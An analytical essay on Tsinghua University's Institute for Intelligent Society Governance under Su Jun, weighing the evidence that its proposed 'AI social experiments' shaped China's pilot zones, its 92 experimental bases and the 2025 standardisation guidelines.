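# The advisory role of Tsinghua University's Institute for Intelligent Society Governance in Chinese AI policy

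## The institute, its director and the leadership's calls to study AI's social effects

The Institute for Intelligent Society Governance is a research institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its scholars study how artificial intelligence affects people, organisations and society, and advise the Chinese government on how to respond. Tsinghua founded the institute in 2019 under Su Jun, a professor of public policy who had long specialised in science and technology. Both the institute and the government use "intelligent society" to mean a society in which AI is used throughout daily life, work and administration.

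The institute's reputation as an adviser rests mostly on "AI social experiments", long-running studies of AI in real use that its scholars say they were the first to propose. In 2021 eight central government departments named 92 sites to run such studies. The university also links its research to national standardisation guidelines that two agencies issued in 2025. How much of this the institute caused is open to dispute, because much of the account comes from Tsinghua itself and China's leaders had asked for research on AI's social effects before the institute existed.

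### Su Jun, his advisers and Range

The institute had both a political and an academic purpose from the start. In Tsinghua University's launch notice, *Tsinghua launches Institute for Intelligent Society Governance*, Xiang Botao, a deputy secretary of the university's Communist Party committee, promised experimental work and systematic studies to help China modernise its governance and take a global lead on the subject.

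That notice has no date. Tsinghua's leaders have since said the institute was founded in 2019. One of them, Guo Yong, vice chair of the university council, gave that year in a speech at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations conference, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025). ICANNWiki's *Institute for Intelligent Society Governance (Tsinghua University)* gives 2021 instead. The university's date is safer. The ministries named the experimental sites in 2021, and the ICANNWiki entry may have confused the two events.

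Su was well placed to advise ministries before the institute was founded. An older biography, Tsinghua University's *SU Jun*, lists two posts on Ministry of Education bodies and a 2004 prize for contributing to the strategic research behind the state's science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020. He had also been a visiting scholar at Harvard and had written a textbook on science and technology policy that many Chinese universities use. By December 2019 he headed Tsinghua's think-tank centre and held a chair at the School of Public Policy and Management. This record makes the institute's own influence harder to judge, because officials may have listened to Su for his experience as a planner rather than for his role at a new institute.

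*智能社会研究* (*Research on the Intelligent Society*), a book by Su's team, lists the co-chairs of the institute's academic advisory committee as Gu Binglin, a former president of Tsinghua, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

Industry money came later, in 2023, when Tsinghua set up a joint institute with Range, a company that runs data centres and supplies computing power to AI firms. Su is its president. According to Tsinghua University's *Joint Institute for Intelligent Society* (2024), it is part of the School of Public Policy and Management and has more than 30 scholars, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral candidates, from fields including automation, computer science and electronics. Range's chair, Zhou Chaonan, is the joint institute's director and wrote a book of Chinese case studies with Su, according to the organisers' account in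 the Internet Governance Forum's *Launch / Award Event #52 Intelligent Society Development & Governance Research* (2025). Zhou also announced a planned Tsinghua fund to support teachers and students in the field.

The joint institute aims both to develop standards for assessing the social impact of intelligent technologies and to speed up the development of general AI, and these aims are in tension. Range makes its money from the second, which is a fair reason to read the joint publications with some care. Range's commercial interest has little bearing on the dispute over influence, however, because the partnership began two years after the ministries had named their sites.

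### What the leadership asked for in 2017 and 2018

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan was mainly about growth. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, described it as a major step towards making the country a global leader in science and technology.

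The State Council also warned that AI was a disruptive technology that could change the structure of employment, strain the law and social ethics, intrude on personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It expected far-reaching effects on government, economic security and social stability, and called for looking ahead, preventing harm early and keeping AI's development "safe, reliable and controllable". A research base of the Ministry of Education reprinted the passage in its *Smart Education Newsletter* (*智慧教育资讯*, 2022), along with many of the other official texts from these years.

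Xi Jinping returned to these worries twice in the autumn of 2018. In a letter to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 September, he listed law, security, employment, ethics and government among the areas where AI raised new questions, and asked countries to work on them together. The more important occasion was on 31 October, when the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. At these sessions, the leaders hear from experts, and the general secretary then sets out the policy line for the rest of the system.

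Xi spoke that day mostly about basic research, core technologies and the use of AI in public services. He also told officials to assess and prevent AI's potential risks. He called for bringing many disciplines together to study its legal, ethical and social problems, so that the country could build laws, institutions and ethical norms for AI.

For a professor of science policy, these remarks were close to an invitation. Chinese universities and ministries routinely treat such remarks as an assignment, and a multidisciplinary institute on AI's social effects, founded the following year, is the kind of response one would expect. Su and his colleagues therefore cannot take credit for putting the subject on the agenda. But in these passages neither the State Council nor Xi said how to study AI's effects, so the institute's claim to influence rests on its methods.

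In *智能社会研究*, Su's team write that a call by ten scholars in the spring of 2019 was the first formal proposal of "intelligent society" as a concept with a definite meaning. They acknowledge in a footnote that the State Council had already made "building an intelligent society" a task in 2017, and that the Japanese government had written of a "super-smart society" in 2016. The team argue that earlier writers mostly meant using AI as a tool to run society, whereas they meant a new form of society that itself needs governing.

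In *Key Ideas and Practical Approaches of Intelligent Social Governance*, Lyu distinguishes using intelligent technology to govern society from governing an intelligent society, and regards the former as the current model. The State Council's task also leaned towards using the technology, in administration, courts, cities and the environment. But the same plan warned about AI's social effects, on jobs, ethics and privacy. The team may have been the first to define the term, but others had already used it and raised the same concern.

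### What an AI social experiment is

An AI social experiment is a long-running study of how AI in real use affects individuals, organisations and society, meant to inform policy. Su and Huang Cui, a professor at Zhejiang University, explained the idea in a *Guangming Daily* newspaper article of 26 December 2019, which the *Smart Education Newsletter* carries in full. Researchers study people and organisations in their ordinary settings, with a political, social or technological change taking the place of a laboratory treatment. Su and Huang's precedent is the Hawthorne studies, which American researchers carried out about a century ago to learn how industrial work affected behaviour.

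A team picks a setting where AI is coming into use, such as a school or a care home, and gathers data on the people there over a long period. It looks for changes that it can trace to the technology and passes the findings to the officials who write rules and standards. In August 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology asked local AI pilot zones for similar research, which was to be long-period, interdisciplinary and empirical, and to observe and record AI's effects on individuals, organisations and society. The Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum 25 Explore the road of intelligent social governance in advance* (2022) records Su's description of the approach as "long-period, multidisciplinary, and wide-field".

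Su and Huang's definition of an experiment is looser than the one used in medicine, because it does not require researchers to assign people at random to groups with and without AI. Tong Lili, another contributor to the newsletter, lists random assignment, replication and control over the intervention as the three classical elements of an experiment, but acknowledges that scholars have no agreed definition of a social experiment.

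Her own example shows how broadly the label can be applied, since it is closer to product testing than to a measurement of how AI affects children. Over three months, her project ran user tests of education apps at a primary school in Guangzhou and a secondary school in Xiong'an, while professional testers ran automated checks. Together they scored 100 apps on 18 items covering the apps' logic, performance under load and interface. The stated goal was to measure how useful and usable the apps' functions were, which is worth knowing before buying software for schools.

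### How professors reach the ministries

Three central agencies matter most for this history. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and also serves as the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which gives it standing in both party and state. It writes binding rules, such as the rules on recommendation algorithms it issued with three other departments in 2022, and it has guided the experimental sites. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans and promotes research, and set the terms for the local AI pilot zones. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) oversees Chinese standards, so a scholar who wants a definition or an indicator to become a national standard will need its approval.

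Professors reach such agencies in several ways, including internal reports and in-person briefings. A university or ministry office passes the reports upwards, and successful ones come back with a leader's handwritten comment. Texts written for senior officials seldom become public, but DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated one expert's text on AI and published it as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

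Commissioned research is another route for policy advice. Zhejiang University (2019) reported in a bulletin on its think tanks that one regional development research centre had taken on 26 topics that year from central decision-making departments and the council that oversees the country's leading think tanks. The bulletin also announced that Huang Zuhui, a professor at the university, had joined an expert advisory committee on rural policy under the party's rural affairs office and the agriculture ministry.

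Seats on such expert bodies give a scholar regular access to drafts and the people who write them. The clearest case at Tsinghua is Xue Lan, a former dean of the same school, rather than Su. In *Xue Lan* (2022), Tsinghua's Schwarzman College listed him as a counsellor to the State Council and chair of the national expert committee on AI governance.

Scholars can also help design a pilot programme and then take part in it. In Tong's account of education experiments, officials set the goals and supervise the work, while research institutes design the method and carry it out. An institute in this position may heavily influence what a programme measures but have very little say in whether it exists.

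Most of this advisory work leaves no public trace. Internal reports are not published, commissioned studies belong to the agency that ordered them, and Chinese policy documents rarely credit the scholars who helped to write them. Outsiders have to rely on published sources, which vary considerably in value.

More of the available material comes from the institute itself than from any other source. At the launch of a book in 2024, Peng Gang, a vice president of Tsinghua, said that the university had led a team of scholars in proposing AI social experiments in 2019, and that the initiative had received "notable attention from the Chinese Government" (captioned record, Internet Governance Forum, *Launch of 2024 White Paper on Intelligent Society Governance*, 2024). Peng was in a position to know about exchanges that outsiders never see, but he was also promoting his university's work, and a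 government can pay attention to a proposal without adopting it.

Shared wording between a scholar's proposal and a later policy can easily mislead, though it looks more objective. In October 2018 Xi called for stronger research on the "legal, ethical and social" problems related to AI. When the national expert committee published its *Governance Principles for New Generation AI* (*新一代人工智能治理原则*) in June 2019, the announcement used the same Chinese phrase, without the word for "related", to explain the committee's creation. Xi had used the phrase first, so the match does not suggest that the committee influenced him. Scholars and ministries all borrow from the leaders' speeches, so a professor's proposal and a ministry's policy can resemble each other simply because both drew on the same speech. A match deserves more weight when the phrase is unusual and the scholar used it before the ministry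 or any leader did.

A government document or official crediting the institute's work as a source of policy would be better evidence than either. The 2024 book launch was a good opportunity to give such credit. Long Kai, a CAC official, spoke just before Peng. He listed the fields in which China should deepen its use of AI, from education and healthcare to domestic service, in the same order as Xi had in 2018. He said that "we have conducted" the social experiments and that the government encourages universities to research the subject, and he praised the Tsinghua book as an example. He did not say where the idea for the experiments had come from.

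## The case that the institute's proposal became a national programme

Su Jun's team trace the experiments to the ten scholars' call of spring 2019. Its title, as given in *智能社会研究*, was an appeal to "carry out AI social experiments" and explore a Chinese path to governing an intelligent society. The team write that all of society responded actively and that one of the book's authors organised the call, but they don't say which. The organiser was very probably Su, who published an article under the same title in a Chinese public administration journal in 2021.

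Su and Huang Cui had claimed priority much earlier, in their *Guangming Daily* article of December 2019. They wrote that scholars from Tsinghua, Zhejiang University and elsewhere had drawn on computer science, sociology, psychology and medicine, and had been the first to recommend "long-period, wide-field, multidisciplinary" AI social experiments as a policy. In the next two sentences they reported that MOST had made social experiments an important part of its AI pilot zones' work, and that the CAC and other ministries had drawn up an action plan for nationwide experiments.

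Su and Huang did not write that the ministries had acted on their recommendation, though most readers would infer that they had. Tsinghua's leaders have been similarly careful since. In the speech transcribed by Digital Watch, Guo Yong said that the experimental bases had come about with the "robust support" of the CAC and other ministries. The phrase makes the government sound like the backer of a university project, but eight government departments had chosen the sites.

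The 2019 proposal did not carry the institute's name either. Su signed the article as head of the think-tank centre, and Huang as a Zhejiang professor. The case is therefore about Su and his circle, and the institute can claim the idea mainly because Su runs the institute.

### What Su and Huang argued

Su and Huang began with the familiar point that technology since the scientific revolution has made people richer but has also brought inequality, social friction and environmental damage. They expected AI to intensify both effects, because it can take over thinking and deciding as well as physical work. They thought it might free people from dangerous or repetitive jobs, and even let people live well without working. But they doubted that a machine would weigh ethics, feeling and culture as people do.

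They took seriously the fear that people would lose control of AI, for which they cited Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They also took seriously the fear that AI would upset the social order, for which they relied on Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor. On this view, robots would replace large numbers of workers, from factories to services, while wealth collected quickly in a few hands, and serious political trouble would follow. Their list of risks also included wider digital divides and a stagnant cultural life.

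They argued for acting early, while AI was only beginning to spread and was not yet "locked in" by investment, habits and standards that would make it hard to change. At that stage, researchers could study AI's effects on a small scale, and the government could use the findings to adjust technical standards and the rules on data and algorithms.

I find no fault with the reasoning as far as it goes, but it pulls against the demand for long-period research.

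Slow effects, such as changes in how children learn or how firms hire, may take a decade to appear, and by then the technology may well be hard to change. Su and Huang did not say how to choose between an early answer and a reliable one.

The Hawthorne studies, which served as their model, have a similar weakness. Researchers now associate them with the "Hawthorne effect", in which people behave differently because they know someone is watching. A reviewer in the *Smart Education Newsletter* doubts the results of a Korean classroom study because a television crew filmed it throughout. Staff at schools and care homes that ministries have picked as national sites are likely to feel watched too.

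Su and Huang wanted to balance market-led risk-taking with safety-minded rules informed by the social sciences. They did not argue for slowing AI down, and they urged China to seize the opportunity and lead the world. That probably made the proposal easy for ministries to accept, because they could study AI's harms without giving up any of their plans for growth.

### MOST's pilot zones

China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) issued its rules for AI pilot zones in August 2019, a few months after the scholars' call. It invited cities with strong universities, laboratories and technology companies to apply, and planned about 20 zones by 2023, according to the English edition of its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019). Eleven zones existed by March 2020.

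Social experiments were part of the zones' purpose from the first year. Li Meng, a vice minister, said on 31 October 2019 that the zones would demonstrate technology, try out policies and run social experiments. Six cities had zones by then: Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) carried his remarks, and China Daily's *人工智能创新发展试验区 AI innovative development pilot zones* (2020) listed the same three purposes the following May.

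The short gap between the call and the guidelines can support either side. A ministry rarely turns a public appeal into formal rules within months, so Su's group may already have been talking to the drafters. Or the ministry may have been planning the experiments anyway, and the scholars knew it.

Contact was close by the autumn. On 12 October more than 100 academics, business people and officials met at Tsinghua for the first national conference on AI social experiments and discussed a work plan. Li Meng told them to keep the aims, content and methods of the experiments focused on AI, to plan for the long term and to build up basic data. In the *Guangming Daily* report that the newsletter reprints, he speaks as the official in charge of the work and does not say whose idea it was.

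By August 2020 Su was leading the national expert group for the experiments. That month he spoke at the seminar that formally launched them in the Tianjin zone, according to Nankai University's *Expert Seminar on Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Experimental Area Social Experiment* (2020). The university described the research as a way to act on Xi Jinping's speech on AI and a letter he had sent to a conference in the city. Such references are routine, so the university's omission of the scholars' call is weak evidence against Su.

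### Comparing the two texts

The wording of the guidelines is the best evidence for Su's side. The table compares phrases from the *Guangming Daily* article with the task that MOST gave the pilot zones, both in translation.

| | Su and Huang, December 2019 | MOST's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | "long-period" | "long-period" |
| Disciplines | "multidisciplinary" | "interdisciplinary" |
| Breadth | "wide-field" | individuals, organisations and society |
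| Subject | AI's "comprehensive impact" | AI's "comprehensive impact" |
| Method | continuous observation, data collection and analysis | continuous observation, scientific recording and comprehensive analysis |
| First aim | "accurately identify" the challenges and shocks AI brings | "precisely identify" AI's challenges |
| Second aim | "deeply grasp" the laws of social evolution in the AI age | "grasp" the laws of social evolution in the AI age |
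| End goal | an intelligent society with "human warmth" | more precise and scientific government |

Two groups working separately would be very unlikely to produce this much overlap. In Chinese, the two versions of the second aim differ only in the adverb. The leadership's best-known statements of 2017 and 2018 set out no method, so they are not the source of the overlap. Either one side copied the other or some of the same people worked on both texts.

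It is much harder to tell who copied whom. The article appeared four months after the original guidelines, so Su and Huang may have borrowed the ministry's language. But MOST revised the guidelines in September 2020 (PRC Ministry of Science and Technology 2020), and the newsletter's editors merged extracts from the two versions. The passage on experiments appears under the 2019 heading, next to a paragraph that mentions the Chengdu–Chongqing economic circle, which the leadership announced only in January 2020. If the passage also comes from the revision, the ministry may have borrowed from the article.

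Only the spring call is early enough to have influenced the original guidelines. Su's team give its title but not its text. The title begins with "carry out AI social experiments", as does MOST's task. The phrase is distinctive, and if the team's date is right, the scholars were using it before the ministry published it. It is therefore fairly likely that the call influenced the name and the basic idea, but the shared phrase doesn't show where the details of the method came from.

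Su and Huang wanted the experiments to help make a humane society, whereas MOST wanted them to improve how government works (last row of the table). The ministry may have adopted the scholars' method for its own purpose.

### The 92 experimental bases

The CAC's part of the programme grew larger than MOST's. In May 2021 the CAC and other departments published a list of model cases from the previous year's AI social experiments. Nine were in education, including a course-selection system in Yuncheng and a teaching-robot project in Guangzhou. By then the Ministry of Education had assigned experiments to six research institutions and ten areas. Su and Huang lectured at the ministry's training courses that June.

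Also in May 2021, eight departments, including the CAC, the Ministry of Education and the National Development and Reform Commission, invited applications to become National Intelligent Society Governance Experimental Bases. They said the purpose was to take AI social experiments further, so Tsinghua is not the only source for the link between the bases and the earlier experiments. In September they named 10 comprehensive bases and 82 specialised ones.

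A comprehensive base covers a whole city, county or urban district. A specialised base works in a single field, such as education, health, elderly care, community governance, urban management, the environment or sport. According to Dalian University of Technology's *State Experimental Base for Intelligent Society Governance*, the university and the city's civil affairs bureau lead Dalian's specialised base for community governance, and the base has 88 faculty members and legal, technical and investment advisers.

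Each applicant needed one organisation to supply the technology, another to provide the setting and a third to analyse data and help write policies and standards. The third requirement gave universities a secure place in the programme. Nineteen of the specialised bases were in education, and their hosts included Tsinghua and Zhejiang University, where the two scholars who wrote the 2019 article worked.

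The departments set the bases four tasks:

- build settings that show leading AI technology in use;
- draw lessons and theory from them, using "social experiments and other research methods";
- write standards and policies to deal with the problems they find;
- redesign administrative procedures to suit an intelligent society.

This list included Su's method, but as one research tool among several, and it came after the technology was in use. The departments also wanted the bases to produce "demonstrations and models" by 2025. A local government that hopes to become a model has little reason to report that its AI system did harm or made no difference, which is a serious problem for a programme meant to find out what AI does to people.

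### The 2021 informatisation plan

In December 2021 the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party body that the CAC serves, put the experiments into its five-year plan for information technology, the 14th Five-Year Plan for National Informatisation (2021). This was a considerable step up from guidelines for a few cities. The experiments had a box of their own among the plan's priority projects, under the name "AI social governance experiments", with six fields:

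- In medicine, researchers were to study AI's effects on patients and providers, and the privacy and ethical problems of using it in disease control.
- In urban management, they were to look at administrative efficiency, traffic and residents' satisfaction.
- In elderly care, they were to examine whether AI goes together with greater happiness among older people and better services, and how it changes care work.
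- In environmental governance, the subjects were new ways of running and supervising the system, along with privacy and data security.
- In education, they were to study the effects on teaching, on learners and on society more widely.
- In risk prevention, they were to explore combining AI with satellites, video surveillance, connected sensors and emergency broadcasting, to spot accidents and natural disasters early.

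The first five fields are close to what Su and Huang had proposed, and the questions about older people and care workers are the kind a long study could answer. Risk prevention, by contrast, is mostly a plan to build warning systems, and the box includes no question about how surveillance on this scale would affect the people under it.

The commission also ordered a research platform to gather data on every element of the social system and run very large simulations of it, with real-time sensing. Su and Huang had asked for continuous data collection in 2019, but their article described nothing like a simulator of society. In the plan's main text, the platform and the experiments come last in a passage on public safety, after measures to monitor pipes, roads, railways and major events. The scholars' term was now in a national plan, but much of the content around it reflected the state's interest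 in using AI to govern.

### Scale, and what remained in 2025

Su gave the fullest figures for the programme in June 2025, at the forum event that Digital Watch transcribed. He said the bases had more than 2,000 application scenarios and about 30,000 participants, but did not explain how he counted them.

These figures average out to roughly 22 scenarios per base and 15 participants per scenario. If the participants are the people under study, most of the scenarios are too small to show much about AI's effects. If they are the researchers, officials and company staff who run the scenarios, the programme is large, but the figure doesn't measure how many people it has studied. Either way, the figures indicate how widely the government spread the programme, not how much of it was experimental.

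In the Internet Governance Forum's *Explore the Road of Intelligent Social Governance in Advance* (2022), session organisers presented the programme as "evidence-based" research based on social experiments. At the same annual forum three years later, Su called it a nationwide "artificial intelligence application program". He was speaking in English to a foreign audience, so the phrase should not be given too much weight, but it fits the order of the four tasks, in which using AI came first.

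The State Council kept the goal of an intelligent society in its "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, its policy for bringing AI into every part of the economy. In the opening paragraph, reprinted in the blog post *Reflections on 石英, 智能社会”研究三题* (2025), it called for faster progress towards an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" but did not mention social experiments. The State Council had already set the same goal in 2017, so repeating it is weak evidence of the scholars' influence. The standardisation guidelines that the CAC and SAMR issued two months before the opinions are closer to Su's method. They provide for "scientific measurement" and for standards on evaluating AI's impact, according to a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China.

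## Ministries, expert committees and the 2025 standardisation guidelines

Su Jun already held an advisory post at the CAC three months before the ministries named the experimental bases. On 23 June 2021 the Ministry of Education ran a training course for the six institutions that were to carry out AI experiments in education. The *Smart Education Newsletter* reports that Su taught there as head of the CAC's national expert group on social experiments, and that Huang Cui taught at a second course two days later as the group's deputy head. The newsletter comes from a ministry research base under a professor at Beijing Normal University, so the evidence for these titles comes from outside the institute.

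By then Su had been leading experts on the experiments for at least ten months. Nankai University had called the earlier body the "overall expert group" for social experiments on "new generation" AI, the label MOST used for its pilot zones. Su may have led one group serving both agencies, or a separate one for each.

Su and Huang were leading the CAC's expert group while the eight departments were choosing the bases, and their own universities were among the winners. If the group helped to judge the applications, its leaders had a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that it did. The group's other members and exact duties are not public. There is also no documentary evidence that Su or a colleague sits on a body set up specifically to guide the bases.

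The group's leaders did help train the people who would run the experiments. The first course drew more than 30 researchers and designers. The CAC sent Wang Zhicheng, a division head in its information technology bureau, to open it alongside an education official. By the end of the course, the six institutions had largely agreed on a framework, a procedure and a set of expected results. The second course drew more than 100 local officials, head teachers and teachers from ten areas. This training is fairly good evidence that Su influenced how officials and researchers ran the programme, regardless of who decided to start it.

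### Joint sessions at the Internet Governance Forum

In 2022 the same CAC bureau also organised an online session at the Internet Governance Forum, with the institute and another Tsinghua centre as hosts. Zhang Peng, a deputy director-general of the bureau, gave the opening speech, according to the Internet Governance Forum. Su and Huang also spoke, as did John Hopcroft, an American computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Wang Yingchun, secretary-general of the expert advisory committee for Shanghai's pilot zone. The panel called for an international fund and a shared data platform for AI social experiments.

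The session shows that the CAC trusted the institute to present Chinese policy to foreigners, but governments often use scholars this way without taking their advice on policy.

In *智能社会研究*, Su's team write that the United Nations has held activities on the intelligent society at the Internet Governance Forum for four years running since 2022, and has invited them to organise these. A Chinese government bureau organised the first session, so "invited" overstates what happened that year. A proposal for the 2023 forum, *Intelligent Society Governance Based on Experimentalism*, was about how governments could use the results of policy experiments to improve regulation. It does not name an organiser, but it is consistent with the team's account.

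The CAC became less visible at these events. It supplied a speaker in 2024, but none of the speakers listed for the June 2025 event was a government official. The three organisers that the Internet Governance Forum listed for that event were all Tsinghua bodies, including the joint institute with Range. Guo Yong, of Tsinghua's university council, thanked the CAC and other ministries for supporting the bases.

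### Xue Lan's committee

Su's expert group is separate from China's national expert committee on AI governance, which Xue Lan chairs. Xue is also at Tsinghua, as dean of a different institute, the Institute for AI International Governance. *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Xue, 2026) introduces him with both titles. In May 2026 he joined a discussion of AI risks that Senator Bernie Sanders convened in Washington. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, which lists the posts of one member of the national committee, places the committee under MOST and dates that member's service on it from 2019.

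The committee writes principles for people who develop, sell and use AI. Its eight principles from 2019 include fairness, respect for privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance", by which it meant spotting and dealing with risks as the technology changes. Under its more specific ethical norms from 2021, people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave it at any time and stop the system, and humans should always bear final responsibility.

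In a 2022 article that the newsletter reprints, Xue sorted the tools of AI governance into three layers. Laws such as the personal information law are at the top. Codes of conduct for companies, including his committee's principles, are in the middle, and technical standards and monitoring tools are at the bottom. Su's work is mostly in the bottom layer, which involves deciding what to measure and how. The committee's achievements therefore can't be credited to the institute merely because both men teach at Tsinghua.

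### What the 2025 guidelines contain

In July 2020, five Chinese government departments, including the CAC, issued a plan for AI standards. Its eight parts ranged from basic software and hardware to safety and ethics. The 2025 guidelines cover how AI affects people once it is in use. The CAC's secretariat and SAMR's general office released them on 10 June 2025, according to SESEC's *China Guidelines for Building Smart Society and Governance Framework*.

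In *智能社会发展与治理标准化指引（2025版）* (2025), the two agencies describe standardisation as writing rules based on "AI social experiments and other scientific, evidence-based methods". They call the experiments the key method of the bases.

The guidelines have little legal force. Local governments, departments, research institutes and companies "may" use them for reference. The language is firmer for the experimental bases, where the guidelines can serve as norms, and for anyone running an experiment, who "must" follow the principles. But the agencies set no penalties and no system of inspection. Digital Policy Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, overstates the guidelines' force by classing them as a "testing requirement".

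There are three groups of principles:

- For society, the agencies want AI to reduce conflict, respect public morals and benefit everyone fairly.
- For individuals, they want it to respect basic rights and informed consent. People who can't or don't want to use a system should have another way to get the service.
- For the technology itself, they want clear responsibility when something goes wrong, continuous assessment of risks and a say for companies, researchers and the public.

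The agencies then divide AI's effects into three levels, with examples of what researchers could measure at each.

| Level | Where AI is used | Possible effects | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Self-driving cars, smart homes, automated customer service | Changes in mood, behaviour, values and relationships | App use, interests and movements; acceptance of the technology; feelings of happiness and safety |
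| Organisation | Education, healthcare, finance | Changes in workflow, duties and structure | Sales, output and quality; speed of response; coordination within an industry |
| Society | Digital government, smart cities, digital villages, emergency management | Changes in public administration, services and participation | Speed of government response; regional growth and energy saving; quality of public services |

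The individual level covers harm, with examples such as the effect of facial recognition on people's sense of safety, and of online games on addiction, overspending and family life. The measures for society are much weaker, because nearly all of them record how well the government performs. A researcher who used only these measures could find that an AI system had sped up a city's services but miss that it had treated some residents unfairly.

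The data collection is also hard to reconcile with the principles. Tracking people's movements and interests is intrusive, and residents can't easily opt out of a system that runs a whole city. The agencies ask for "necessary" ethical review but don't say who should carry it out or who could stop a study.

### The standards still to come

The last part of the guidelines is a plan for standards in five groups, with 25 categories between them:

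- general standards for terms, classification and guidance;
- standards for principles, including ethics, safety and human welfare;
- standards for nine fields of use;
- standards for technology and methods, including how to run a social experiment and how to handle its data;
- standards for judging results, including social impact, the performance of the bodies using AI and the risks of the experiments themselves.

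The nine fields overlap with those of the bases, but the agencies added energy, the economy, and law and politics. The last of these covers AI in courts, prosecutors' offices and anti-corruption work. The added fields include some of the most serious social questions. The economic standards, for instance, should address unemployment and inequality, and the legal standards should ensure that algorithms reach reasonable decisions.

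Most of these entries are a sentence or two long. They list the standards officials should write, but don't specify how much unemployment is too much or how to test whether a court's algorithm is reasonable. Much of the guidelines' practical value will depend on standards that others have yet to draft.

### How a school experiment would work

An experiment has three phases, which the agencies call organised application, scientific measurement and comprehensive feedback. A city could run an experiment to find out whether an AI maths tutor helps its pupils, for example.

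In the first phase, the city chooses the software and the schools, preferably ones that already use the tutor, to avoid paying for duplicate systems. It needs the schools to provide the setting, a company to supply the technology and a university to do the research. Together they agree on a plan, a budget and access to data, and prepare for ethical problems. Under the principles, pupils and their parents should know what the software does and be able to choose ordinary teaching instead.

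In the second phase, the researchers decide what matters and how to measure it. They might measure learning by test scores, wellbeing by a questionnaire, and teachers' work by the hours spent on marking. They divide the schools into a group that uses the tutor and a group that doesn't, taking care to treat disadvantaged pupils fairly. Then they collect the data and compare the groups.

In the third phase, the partners weigh the results against what the technology can do, what people will accept and local economic conditions. They might propose a limit on daily screen time or a test that software must pass before a school may buy it. They also assess how well they ran the experiment and send their findings to the authorities and others concerned.

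A large American study, which the newsletter summarises, shows how much depends on the second phase. Researchers led by John Pane of RAND, a policy research organisation, tested algebra teaching that combined ordinary lessons with tutoring software in 73 high schools and 74 middle schools. They paired similar schools and randomly chose one from each pair to use the software. The software made no difference to results in the first year. In the second, it raised a typical high-school student's score by about eight percentile points, but the middle schools still showed no significant gain.

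A Chinese city could follow the guidelines fully and still miss this result. The agencies set no minimum length for experiments, so the city could stop after a year and conclude that the tutor was useless. They also ask only for a "reasonable" type of experiment and "scientific" grouping, so the city could let keen schools volunteer to use the tutor. If those schools then did better, nobody would know whether the software or the teachers caused the improvement.

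Even so, the procedure is stricter than the one used in some projects that Chinese schools have called social experiments. In one case in the newsletter, a Shanghai teacher set reading-aloud homework, used speech-recognition software to mark it, and reported that pupils' classical Chinese improved. The account mentions no comparison group, so the pupils may have improved through practice alone. The guidelines would have required a second class that did not use the software.

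### Tsinghua's part in writing them

Tsinghua's public claim to a part in the guidelines rests on one sentence in Guo Yong's speech of 24 June 2025, and what he said is uncertain. The machine-made transcript from Digital Watch has "We expect impactful research in this field by Tsinghua University", followed by the China National Institute of Standardization and other institutions. The Internet Governance Forum captions have "This is impactful research is field by the university", and call the standardization institute an institute of "nationalization". The forum warns that its captions are not an authoritative record.

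Guo had just said that the CAC and SAMR organised the work on the guidelines. This is a guess, but he may then have said that the result "reflects" research by Tsinghua and the other institutions, since "reflects" sounds a little like "we expect" and would make sense in context. Even if he did, he was claiming only that the guidelines drew on Tsinghua's research, not that Tsinghua drafted them.

He also said the public would see the guidelines soon, although the CAC had published them two weeks earlier. He was probably reading from a speech written before 10 June. If so, Tsinghua knew about the guidelines before the public did, which is unsurprising because it had helped with them.

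The wording of the guidelines is much better evidence. In September 2020 Su, Huang and Wei Yuming published *社会实验：人工智能社会影响研究的新路径* (*Social Experiments: A New Path for Research on AI's Social Impact*), which the *Smart Education Newsletter* reprints. They divided an AI social experiment into organised application, scientific measurement and comprehensive feedback. Almost five years later, the agencies used the same three terms in the same order in the guidelines.

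The two texts match in much more than the names. They contain an identical passage of nearly fifty Chinese characters on collecting data through observation, questionnaires, "big-data capture" and "social computing", and an identical list of factors to weigh in the final phase. Both also give the same example, studying AI's effect on people's behaviour through changes in how they travel.

Unlike with the overlap with MOST's pilot-zone rules, it is clear here which text came first. The drafters almost certainly took the procedure from the 2020 paper or something closely related to it. The main alternative is that both texts drew on an unpublished CAC plan for the experiments, which existed by the end of 2019. But Su was soon leading expert groups for that work, so he may well have contributed to the plan too.

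The agencies left out one important part of the method. Su, Wei and Huang had written that researchers should try to give every person or organisation the same chance of ending up in either group. The agencies may have thought this impractical for schools and city governments, but it did more than any other part of the method to distinguish an experiment from a demonstration project. The rule about three partners came from the ministries' own 2021 call for applications.

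The division into individuals, organisations and society is weaker evidence of Tsinghua's influence. *智能社会研究* uses the same three levels, but MOST had used them in 2019 and they are common in social science.

Some of the principles seem to come from Xue Lan's committee. The agencies' phrase about promptly finding and resolving risks that may arise appears word for word in the committee's 2019 principles, and their ban on malicious use that breaks the rules repeats a phrase from the committee's 2021 norms. The drafters evidently worked from several sources, and the institute's claim is strongest for the experimental procedure.

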